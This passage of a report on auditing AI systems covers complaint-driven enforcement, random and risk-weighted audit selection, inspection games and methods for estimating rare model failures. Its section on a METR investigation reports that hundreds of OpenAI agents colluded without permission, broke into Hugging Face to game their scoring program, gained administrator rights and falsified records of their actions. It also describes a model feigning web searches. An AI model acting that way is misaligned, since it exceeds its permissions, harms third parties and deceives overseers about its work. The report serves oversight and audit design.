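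In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. The first point is weak because an agency that waits for complaints and loses most of them would see little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and more technical help with reviews. Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. Complaint calls may now reach the right office, but an employer that nobody complains about still faces little risk of investigation.

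### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The conspicuous intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 led to an outside investigation by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. No law required the investigation. OpenAI agreed to it on 29 July, 16 days after the period it covered ended, and the three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) on 26 August.

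The agreement listed seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the agents' cybersecurity test had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. It also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

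OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. The attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked.

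An inspector could hardly have discovered this by testing one agent at a time. The investigators needed the messages to see how the agents divided up the work, and the transcripts to see why each one took part. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI provided a much broader set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first and included agents that had used the message board without necessarily joining the attack. If the work had ended after the two days originally planned, the report would have been based on a sample chosen by the company under investigation.

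Some of the evidence was missing or uncertain. METR estimates that it had records of slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board, but agents had also communicated elsewhere. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages before OpenAI copied them on 20 July, but could not rule this out, because by 19 July agents had obtained administrator rights on the system that held the messages. An authority that wants to investigate such incidents needs a rule for preserving records immediately, before it has chosen an investigator.

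The investigators couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators need to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples for an inquiry to be thorough. The investigators in the OpenAI case had transcripts and interviews but could do none of these things with the main model. The EU regulation would let the Commission demand much of this access for models the Act covers.

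There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, missed a large amount of data at one stage, and tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR noticed no deliberate lying but was not confident that it would have. It is strange for an auditor to rely on a participant in an incident to summarise the evidence, but METR had so little time that it would otherwise have left most of the evidence unread.

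OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It stands by its findings but admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

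### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for routine visits to chemical plants, but it also lets any member country demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory if it suspects that member of breaking the treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, sends the inspectors.

Under Article IX of the treaty, the suspected country must receive at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of member governments, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request, on the grounds that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. In the EU, by contrast, nothing happens after an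 expert alert unless the Commission decides to act.

Under the treaty's rules for these visits, set out in FAS's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the two sides settle the boundary of the site before the inspectors enter. The inspected country has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach its border to let them inside. With the minimum notice, it could have five days between learning of the inspection and letting them in. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. Once the team reaches the site's boundary, it can watch the exits itself and take air and soil samples from outside.

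Once inspectors are inside, the country can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". It can cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers, or limit the inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is innocent. A similar arrangement could protect trade secrets at an AI company, but the five days would be a much greater problem, because a developer can replace a system prompt in seconds, while nerve agents may leave traces in the soil. Inspectors would need the company to freeze its records and settings as soon as it received the notice.

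By July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, no country had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Yet the United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and OPCW teams have worked on the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. Governments preferred to arrange these missions case by case.

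Countries have several reasons to avoid the formal procedure. A country that asks for an inspection publicly accuses another government, and it must supply the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how its intelligence services work. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim that they cleared it. The Executive Council must then consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay some of the inspection's cost.

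A member can also take the milder step of asking the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another country, which has ten days to provide one. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records such a request, submitted by France and other countries in March 2026. Governments can also bypass the treaty. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a coalition led by the United States responded with air strikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

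A right that nobody exercises can also become harder to use. The OPCW trains inspectors for these visits, but 51 of its 193 members had not designated a point of entry for them by May 2025, and 20 had not given usable visa information. By November 2026 the organisation was also missing a quarter of its €83 million yearly budget, mainly because of unpaid American contributions, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

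Even unused, the right may have deterred some violations, because a government considering a secret weapons plant cannot be sure that its rivals will never use the right. But the record suggests that AI audits should not depend on one government or company being willing to accuse another. A law could instead require an outside audit after every incident of a defined kind, such as a developer's agents breaking into another company's systems. Nobody would have to make an accusation to start an audit, although the developer would still have a reason to keep the incident quiet.

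## Choosing systems at random

A regulator that relies on triggers misses violators that don't set any off. Random selection can reach them, because any system on the list could be chosen, whether or not anyone has complained about it. It also costs far less than auditing the whole list, but most of the systems chosen will have nothing wrong with them.

### The chance of finding a violator

Suppose a regulator has a register of 200 systems and can audit 20 of them (the numbers are invented). Ten of the 200 break a rule, but the regulator does not know which. It picks 20 different systems at random.

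It is easiest to start with the chance of missing all ten violators. The first system drawn is innocent with probability 190/200. If it is, then 189 of the remaining 199 systems are innocent, and so on for 20 draws:

190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181 ≈ 0.34.

The regulator therefore draws at least one violator about 66 per cent of the time. For N systems, D violators and n audits, the chance is

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

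where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The bottom of the fraction counts all the possible draws, and the top counts those that contain no violator.

The test must also detect the violators that the regulator draws. If its sensitivity is 60 per cent and the regulator draws k violators, it misses all of them with probability 0.4^k. Weighted by the probability of drawing each number of violators, the chance of catching at least one in 20 audits is 47 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for a perfect test. Doubling the number of audits to 40 would raise it to 73 per cent.

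| Violators among the 200 systems | Chance that 20 audits catch at least one, with a perfect test | The same, with 60 per cent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 19% | 12% |
| 5 | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 66% | 47% |
| 20 | 89% | 72% |

Random sampling tends to find common violations but miss rare ones. If a single chatbot on the register could help someone make a pathogen, 20 random audits would probably miss it. Even with ten violators and a perfect test, the regulator would need 51 audits for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

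On average, the 20 audits in the example catch 0.6 of the ten violators, so more than nine carry on as before. If random audits are worth paying for, it must be mainly because they discourage violations or show how common violations are.

### Penalties large enough to deter

Each violator in the example has a 10 per cent chance of selection, and the test then catches it 60 per cent of the time, so its risk of being caught is 0.10 × 0.60 = 6 per cent a year. A company that cares only about money, and keeps the gain from breaking the rule even if caught, will obey only if 6 per cent of the penalty is more than that gain. The penalty must therefore be more than 1/0.06, or about 17, times the gain.

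Few penalties are that large. At these odds, Illinois's $1 million maximum for a first violation would deter only violations worth less than $60,000 to the company. The real odds in Illinois should be higher, because the state requires a yearly audit of every large developer. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would deter violations worth up to 0.18 per cent of turnover, which for Alphabet is more than €540 million. A regulator with smaller fines therefore has to audit more often to deter the same violations.

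A company may also fear bad publicity or lawsuits, which would make it easier to deter than this calculation suggests. But a company that doesn't know it is breaking a rule can't be deterred. That may well be the usual case with unlisted capabilities, since the company might never have looked for them.

The chance of detection grows if the violation continues. With a fresh draw each year, a violator has about a 27 per cent chance of being caught within five years. This assumes that each test has an independent 60 per cent chance of finding the violation. A test that misses a violation because nobody wrote the right question will probably miss it again the next year.

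### Inspection games

A company that can predict the audits can break the rules between them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems in other industries, cites a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, first for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to accounting, insurance and pollution.

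Melvin Dresher devised one of the earliest inspection games, for an arms reduction treaty. An inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The other side may violate the treaty in one period at most, and it can count the inspector's visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) explains that both sides should act at random while inspections remain but are too few to cover every remaining period. Otherwise, the violator could predict a period without a visit, or the inspector could predict when the violation would happen and visit then.

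The smallest version has two months and one inspection. Suppose a company gains 1 if it breaks the rule unnoticed, loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and gets 0 if it follows the rule. If the company can't tell whether the inspection has already taken place, the inspector can toss a coin to choose the month. The company then has an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 1 by breaking the rule, so its expected gain is 0.

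Now suppose the company sees the inspector arrive. Let p be the chance of an inspection in January. Cheating in January is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. If the company waits and the inspection happens in January, it can cheat safely in February and gain 1. Otherwise it knows the inspector must come in February, so it behaves and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth p. The inspector does best by making the two options equally attractive, so 1 − 2p = p and p = 1/3. The company can now expect to gain 1/3, entirely because it can see when the inspector has used up the only visit.

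Allowing repeat visits, as with surprise audits, removes most of this advantage and only slightly reduces coverage. If the regulator drew five of the 200 systems from the full list each quarter, instead of 20 once a year, a given system's chance of being drawn at least once in the year would fall only from 10 to 9.6 per cent, because some systems could be drawn more than once.

The inspector also gains by committing to the odds in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* describes a version in which the inspector does this, and the other side then obeys the rules as long as the inspector has inspections left. In the two-month game, the company would obey the rules in January and cheat in February only if the inspector had come in January. An AI regulator could commit by publishing its selection rule and drawing the systems in public, as lotteries do. This would also make it harder for a minister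 to keep a favoured company out of the draw.

In the simplest inspection games, inspectors never make mistakes. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes models that add two kinds of error, false alarms against innocent parties and missed violations. The chance of missing a violation is one minus the test's sensitivity, or 40 per cent in the example with 200 systems.

### Stratified and risk-weighted draws

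A simple random draw can miss an important group by chance. If ten of the 200 systems give medical advice, the regulator will draw none of them about a third of the time, by the same calculation as for the ten violators. A stratified draw prevents this by dividing the list into groups, or strata, and drawing a set number from each. The regulator might draw four of the ten medical systems and 16 of the other 190.

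A medical system now has a 40 per cent chance of selection, and any other system has about 8 per cent. The regulator must correct for this when it estimates how common violations are. Each medical violator it finds counts as 10/4 = 2.5 violators, and each violator elsewhere counts as 190/16, or about 12. Statisticians call this Horvitz-Thompson estimation. It works because a system that is selected with probability p, and counted 1/p times when selected, counts once on average.

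In a risk-weighted draw, each system's probability of selection rises with its risk score. The score might depend on the number of users, the tools that the system controls and its past incidents. To estimate violations across all systems, the regulator weights each audited system by the inverse of its probability, which works as long as every probability is known and none is zero. A violator that had a 2 per cent chance of selection counts as 50 systems, so selecting just one such system can change the estimate greatly. Regulators can limit this effect by setting a minimum probability for every system.

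### One budget spent three ways

The regulator with 200 systems could choose the 20 it audits at random, by highest risk score, or by a mixture of the two. Suppose the score works fairly well, so that the 15 systems with the highest scores include three of the ten violators and the next five include one more. The test again catches 60 per cent of the violators audited. The table also shows what would happen if all ten violators had learned to keep their scores low.

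| Plan | Violators caught on average if the score works | If violators have learned to score low | What the regulator learns about low-scoring systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 0.6 | 0.6 | A very rough estimate |
| 20 with the highest scores | 2.4 | 0 | Nothing |
| 15 with the highest scores, 5 at random from the rest | 1.9 | 0.2 | Very little in one year, more as results accumulate |

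When the score works, choosing systems by score catches four times as many violators as choosing at random. But a regulator that chooses only by score has no way to find out that the score has stopped working. If it found no violations among the 20 highest-scoring systems, it could report that the industry had improved even if the violators had only moved down the list.

The mixed plan catches, on average, half a violator fewer a year than choosing entirely by score, but it gives the regulator some information about the other 185 systems, though not much at first. The plan's five random audits have only about an 11 per cent chance of catching any of the seven violators among those systems in a given year. Over five years, that rises to about 44 per cent if the systems and the rule stay much the same, which is a generous assumption for AI.

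Even the fully random plan gives a poor estimate of the number of violators. With a perfect test, each violator found among the 20 audited systems would represent ten on the whole list, so the regulator's estimate could only be a multiple of ten. A regulator with so few audits should probably use most of them on the riskiest systems, keep a few random ones every year, and wait for several years of results before publishing a violation rate.

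### Evidence from tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs random and risk-based audits side by side. It selects about 15,000 tax returns a year by stratified random sampling and examines them almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a model that scores other returns for risk. Returns with high scores are more likely to be selected for separate audits, which aim to collect money.

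Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could both find understated tax and estimate how much there was across all returns. The team, which included IRS staff, treated the randomly audited returns from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, because the IRS already knew how much tax each one had understated. They used competing methods to select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and repeated this 20 times with different subsets of the data.

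Adaptive bin sampling is a risk-weighted way to select tax returns for audit. A model predicts the underpaid tax on each return and sorts the returns into bins of similar risk. The method then picks a bin, with a higher chance of picking riskier ones, and draws a return from it at random.

| Method | Underpaid tax found | Average error in the estimate for all returns | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that found less than $200 |
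|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted risk | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

Choosing the riskiest returns found more than three times as much money as choosing at random. It also produced the most misleading estimate, which was out by 16 per cent on average but varied so little between runs that an official would have no reason to doubt it. Adaptive bin sampling removed nearly all this bias and found about 5 per cent less money than choosing the riskiest returns, a difference that could be due to chance. But its estimates had twice the spread of those from random selection, so any single estimate could be far out. Another setting reduced the spread to 24.5 per cent but also reduced the money found by a further $1 million.

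Henderson and colleagues also tried choosing a tenth of the returns at random and the rest by predicted risk. When a model estimated the total from all the results, this mix cut the bias from 16.4 to 6.1 per cent. A random share can therefore be useful even if it is too small to give a good estimate by itself.

An AI regulator could not simply copy these methods. It would have perhaps 20 audits a year instead of 600, no long record of past results to train a model on, and no measure of harm as convenient as dollars. It would therefore have to assign risk scores largely by judgement. Untested judgement may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed, which is another reason to include some random audits.

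### Random checks on software releases

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at the music-streaming company Spotify, examines a similar blind spot in how product teams decide whether to release a change to a system built on a language model. The team can run a quick automated test, called an eval, or a slower A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's.

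To save time, a team might release any change with a high eval score, drop any change with a low one, and run A/B tests only on those in between. The team then stops measuring how the high-scoring changes affect users. If developers learn to raise the score without improving the product, the remaining A/B tests may show almost nothing unusual. Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of the high-scoring changes to an A/B test anyway.

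He simulated a product for which very high scores suddenly stopped indicating better results. Without random audits, 31 per cent of the changes released on their scores alone brought no benefit or did harm, above the promised maximum of 10 per cent. A monitor that used only the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7 per cent of the simulated runs. When the team audited 40 per cent of the high-scoring changes, it detected the problem in 96 per cent of runs, typically after three or four rounds of releases.

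The simulation concerns an in-house measure of product quality, not safety, and 40 per cent is a much larger share than most regulators could afford. But a regulator that exempts low-risk systems from audits has the same problem, because it will receive no test results from the systems it has assumed to be safe.

### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors can also choose at random after deciding which systems to examine. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test a different arrangement.

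The sample contained all 473 plants subject to the audit rule around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Roughly half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements.
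- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without notice and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid more to the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers'.

Towards the end of the experiment, engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported compliance in 29 per cent of readings.

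The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants improved most. They also risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

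Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also didn't test the random selection of plants, because the audit rule applied to every plant in both groups.

### What carries over to AI

Under the Illinois Act, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Raji and colleagues draw on the Gujarat experiment to argue that a regulator or accreditation body should choose AI auditors, or that a central fund should pay them. They also cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supply-chain audits, which found that auditors were more lenient towards companies they had inspected before. Random assignment would help with this too, because a company would usually get a different auditor each time.

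There may not yet be enough AI auditors to assign them at random. Dozens of audit firms took part in Gujarat, all qualified to do much the same job. Few AI auditors can assess a leading model, and some have worked for the developer they would have to examine. If only three are qualified and two have a conflict of interest, a random draw can only pick the third. Random assignment is more practical for the many companies that build products on other companies' models. California's public register of auditors, due in 2029, could provide names for the draw.

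Random re-checks should also work well for tests of behaviour. A second team could repeat a fifth of the auditor's test questions and see whether it gets similar results. This would be cheaper than sending engineers to a factory, but the provider would have to keep the tested snapshot and its settings available. Otherwise, if the results differed, nobody could tell whether the auditor had been careless or the system had changed.

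Re-checks are less useful when the auditor has to make a judgement. Two engineers can measure the smoke from the same chimney and compare their figures, but two auditors who read the same documents might honestly disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its safety framework. Paying auditors for accuracy is even harder in such cases, because there is no agreed correct answer.

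### Systems missing from the list

A random draw can select only systems in the sampling frame, and for AI the frame is usually incomplete. Raji and colleagues point out that organisations rarely disclose their use of algorithms, which makes it hard to know whom to audit. Companies that break other rules may also be the least likely to register their systems.

A regulator can estimate how much its register is missing. Suppose its staff search app stores and company websites and find 50 chatbots, 40 of which are on the register. The register probably leaves out about a fifth of the chatbots that such a search can find. It may leave out a far larger share of the systems that the public never sees, such as software that ranks job applicants or screens tenants.

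Another approach is to build the list from suppliers' records. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend this for a treaty whose inspectors need to know where all the important data centres are. They would rather track AI chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none leave. A regulator of AI products could similarly ask the companies that sell access to models for lists of their business customers. Those lists would miss anyone who downloads a model with published weights and runs it privately.

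The regulator must also decide what counts as one system. A single model may run inside thousands of products, each with its own system prompt and filters. If every product has one entry, a homework helper with 50 users is as likely to be selected as a chatbot with 50 million. The regulator could correct for this by giving products with more users a higher chance of selection.

### When to audit everyone

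Random selection makes little sense for developers of the most capable models, because there are so few that a regulator could audit them all. At Brundage and colleagues' lowest cost estimate, auditing ten leading developers would cost about $3 million to $6 million a year. If one of them could cause a catastrophe, it would be hard to justify leaving its audit to chance to save a few hundred thousand dollars. Raji and colleagues found that many audit schemes in other industries cover everyone, and that regulators use risk scores or complaints to choose whom to audit when they lack the resources to audit everyone.

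In such a scheme, the regulator can still decide at random when to test each developer, which of its models to examine most closely and which of the auditor's findings to re-check. It can limit random selection of whole systems to the much longer list of products built on those developers' models.

### Fairness to companies that follow the rules

On average, 19 of the 20 companies drawn in the example would have done nothing wrong, but they would still have to answer questions, provide access and perhaps pay part of the cost. Henderson and colleagues report that critics make the same complaint about random tax audits. Taxpayers who owe nothing may regard an audit as unfair, and some research suggests that being audited can make them less compliant afterwards. In the tax study, choosing by predicted risk reduced the share of audits that found less than $200 but did not come close to eliminating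 such audits.

The alternatives to random selection can be unfair in less visible ways. Selection by complaint depends on who complains, and Raji and colleagues cite research showing that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems to a city's 311 line. With risk scoring, a company may be rated worse because it resembles past offenders. A lottery with equal odds avoids both problems, and so does a fixed schedule.

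A regulator can also reduce the burden on companies. It could briefly test each randomly drawn company's system through an ordinary account, which takes up none of the company's time, and begin a full audit only if the results look worrying. Small companies could have a lower chance of selection, but it should not be zero, because a company that knows it will never be drawn has nothing to fear from the audits, however large the penalty.

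## Sampling the behaviour of one deployed system

Once a regulator has chosen a system to audit, the auditor takes another sample, this time of the system's interactions, because a popular chatbot may answer ten million questions a day, far too many to read. An interaction may be one question and answer or a whole conversation. The task is simplest when the auditor already knows what to look for, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, and wants to know how often the chatbot provides them. Finding behaviour that nobody has defined requires other methods.

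### Where the interactions come from

An auditor can read logs of real use, write prompts, or have a second AI model play the part of a user.

| Source | Whose use it represents | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Users whose conversations the provider kept and may share | The provider's cooperation or a legal power, and safeguards for users' privacy | Very rare failures seldom appear |
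| The auditor's own prompts | Nobody's in particular | An ordinary account | They do not show how often failures happen in normal use |
| Simulated users | The users that the designer of the simulation had in mind | An ordinary account and a second model, preferably with real conversations to imitate | Simulated users may not behave like real ones |

Auditors can directly measure how often users meet a failure only from logs, and even then some people are left out. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The OpenAI team used only conversations from people who had let the company use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI staff and conversations with attached files. Software removed identifying details before the analysis, and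 the team published only overall rates. These precautions are sensible, but somebody planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat, so the published rates could be too low for some of the behaviour that most worries regulators.

An outside auditor might not need copies of the conversations, because the provider could run the auditor's grading software on its own computers and hand over only the counts. That would protect users' privacy, but the auditor would need some way to check that the provider had run the software on the whole log.

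Auditors can also replay logged conversations. Williams and colleagues took real conversations up to one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For some of these behaviours, all involving disallowed content such as sexual material, the team could compare the replays with a set of hard prompts that had caused trouble before. The replays were right 92 per cent of the time for these behaviours, compared with 54 per cent for the hard prompts.

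The replays were less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the predictions for only 11 of 20 behaviours were more accurate than simply assuming no change. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. It attributes most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live service. OpenAI was testing its own method on its own private logs, so outsiders can't repeat the study exactly.

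They can do something similar with public conversations. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users allowed researchers to publish in return for free access. Williams and colleagues found that rates estimated by replaying WildChat differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private logs. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a rare one, at least for chatbots. Replaying an AI agent's work is harder because the agent also needs realistic replies from the files, programs and websites it uses.

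An auditor's own prompts are better for finding out whether a system can fail. They can cover nerve agents thoroughly even if only one user in a million asks about them. But if 400 of 1,000 hard prompts produce a harmful answer, that does not mean 40 per cent of users receive one. Written tests are also easy to recognise. When the OpenAI team asked a model to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model classed at least 98.9 per cent of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of the real ones. Exam-style questions were one sign of a test.

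Simulated users are useful for finding failures that develop over several messages, which a list of single prompts would miss. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares simulated conversations with real ones from customer-service agents. The simulated conversations resembled the real ones more than off-topic conversations did, but this is a weak test of realism. They were also substantially longer than the real ones, in both words and messages. A failure rate per simulated conversation could therefore be misleading, because the agent has more chances to go wrong in each one.

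### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor checks n randomly chosen answers and finds no failures. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

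p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a system with a failure rate above 3/n would produce a random sample of n uses with no failures less than 5 per cent of the time. The table applies the rule to an imaginary chatbot with ten million uses a day.

| Trials without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
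| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

At a failure rate of one in a million, this chatbot would fail about ten times a day. To show that the rate is no higher than that, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure. A chatbot with exactly that failure rate would pass such a test only 5 per cent of the time. Even one that fails once in ten million uses would pass only about 74 per cent of the time, because the test allows no failures. One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

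The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the use the auditor cares about. Asking 100 questions 10,000 times each is not the same as a million independent trials, because the next user may ask something else.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models with published weights on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the questions when it always chose its most likely next word. When the researchers let its answers vary and asked each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

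Rewording a question also changed the estimated risk. The team estimated that another model, Phi-4, would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes less than once in a million tries, but for the worst of 25 paraphrases the estimate was 19 per cent. An auditor with a fixed number of trials should therefore usually spread them over many differently worded questions.

### Sampling where failures are likely

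An auditor who samples interactions evenly wastes most of the effort on harmless ones. The auditor can instead divide the log into strata and sample the risky ones more heavily, with the same weighting that a regulator uses for a stratified draw of systems. Strata also separate different kinds of use. Vadlamani and colleagues note that teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software may use the same model in very different ways, so an overall average could hide a problem that affects only one group.

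Suppose that the imaginary chatbot fails ten times in ten million conversations, and that a filter that takes little compute picks out the 100,000 conversations that mention dangerous chemicals. If nine of the ten failures are among them, a random sample of 33,000 of these conversations will contain about three failures on average. Without the filter, the auditor would have to read three million conversations to find as many.

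Stratification helps much less when an auditor wants an upper bound on the total number of failures. If the auditor also reads 33,000 of the other 9.9 million conversations and finds no failures, the failure rate across those 9.9 million could still be as high as about 1 in 11,000 by the rule of three, or some 900 failures a day. To rule these out, the auditor would need to read far more conversations or have good evidence that the filter misses few failures.

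Importance sampling goes further by changing the model so that it fails more often, then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model's internal activity in a way that makes refusals less likely. They draw k answers from the altered copy and estimate the original's failure rate for a given question as

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the altered copy give exactly x. If the altered copy gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

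On their test questions, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. The researchers could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would contain no failure about 95 per cent of the time. But the method needs the model's weights, which few outside auditors have. It also gives the failure rate for one question at a time, so the auditor still has to know how often people ask each question.

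A poorly chosen altered copy can make the estimate badly wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the case where the copy seldom produces some kinds of failure that the original produces. Most samples then contain none of those failures, and the estimate is too low. When one does appear, its weight p(x)/q(x) is so large that it can dominate the estimate.

Two other recent methods do not use an altered copy of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses the original model and directs more sampling towards the more informative half-finished answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) treats the model as a black box and searches for the prompts that cause the worst behaviour. It requires an explicit probability for every possible prompt, so its failure rates apply to real users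 only if their prompts have a similar distribution.

### Forecasting from the worst results

An auditor can also estimate how bad the worst cases will be without seeing any failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by using differences in risk between questions a chatbot has declined. The chatbot might answer one such question harmfully once in a billion tries and another once in a thousand.

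The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each question in a test set.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of questions that score at least ψ.
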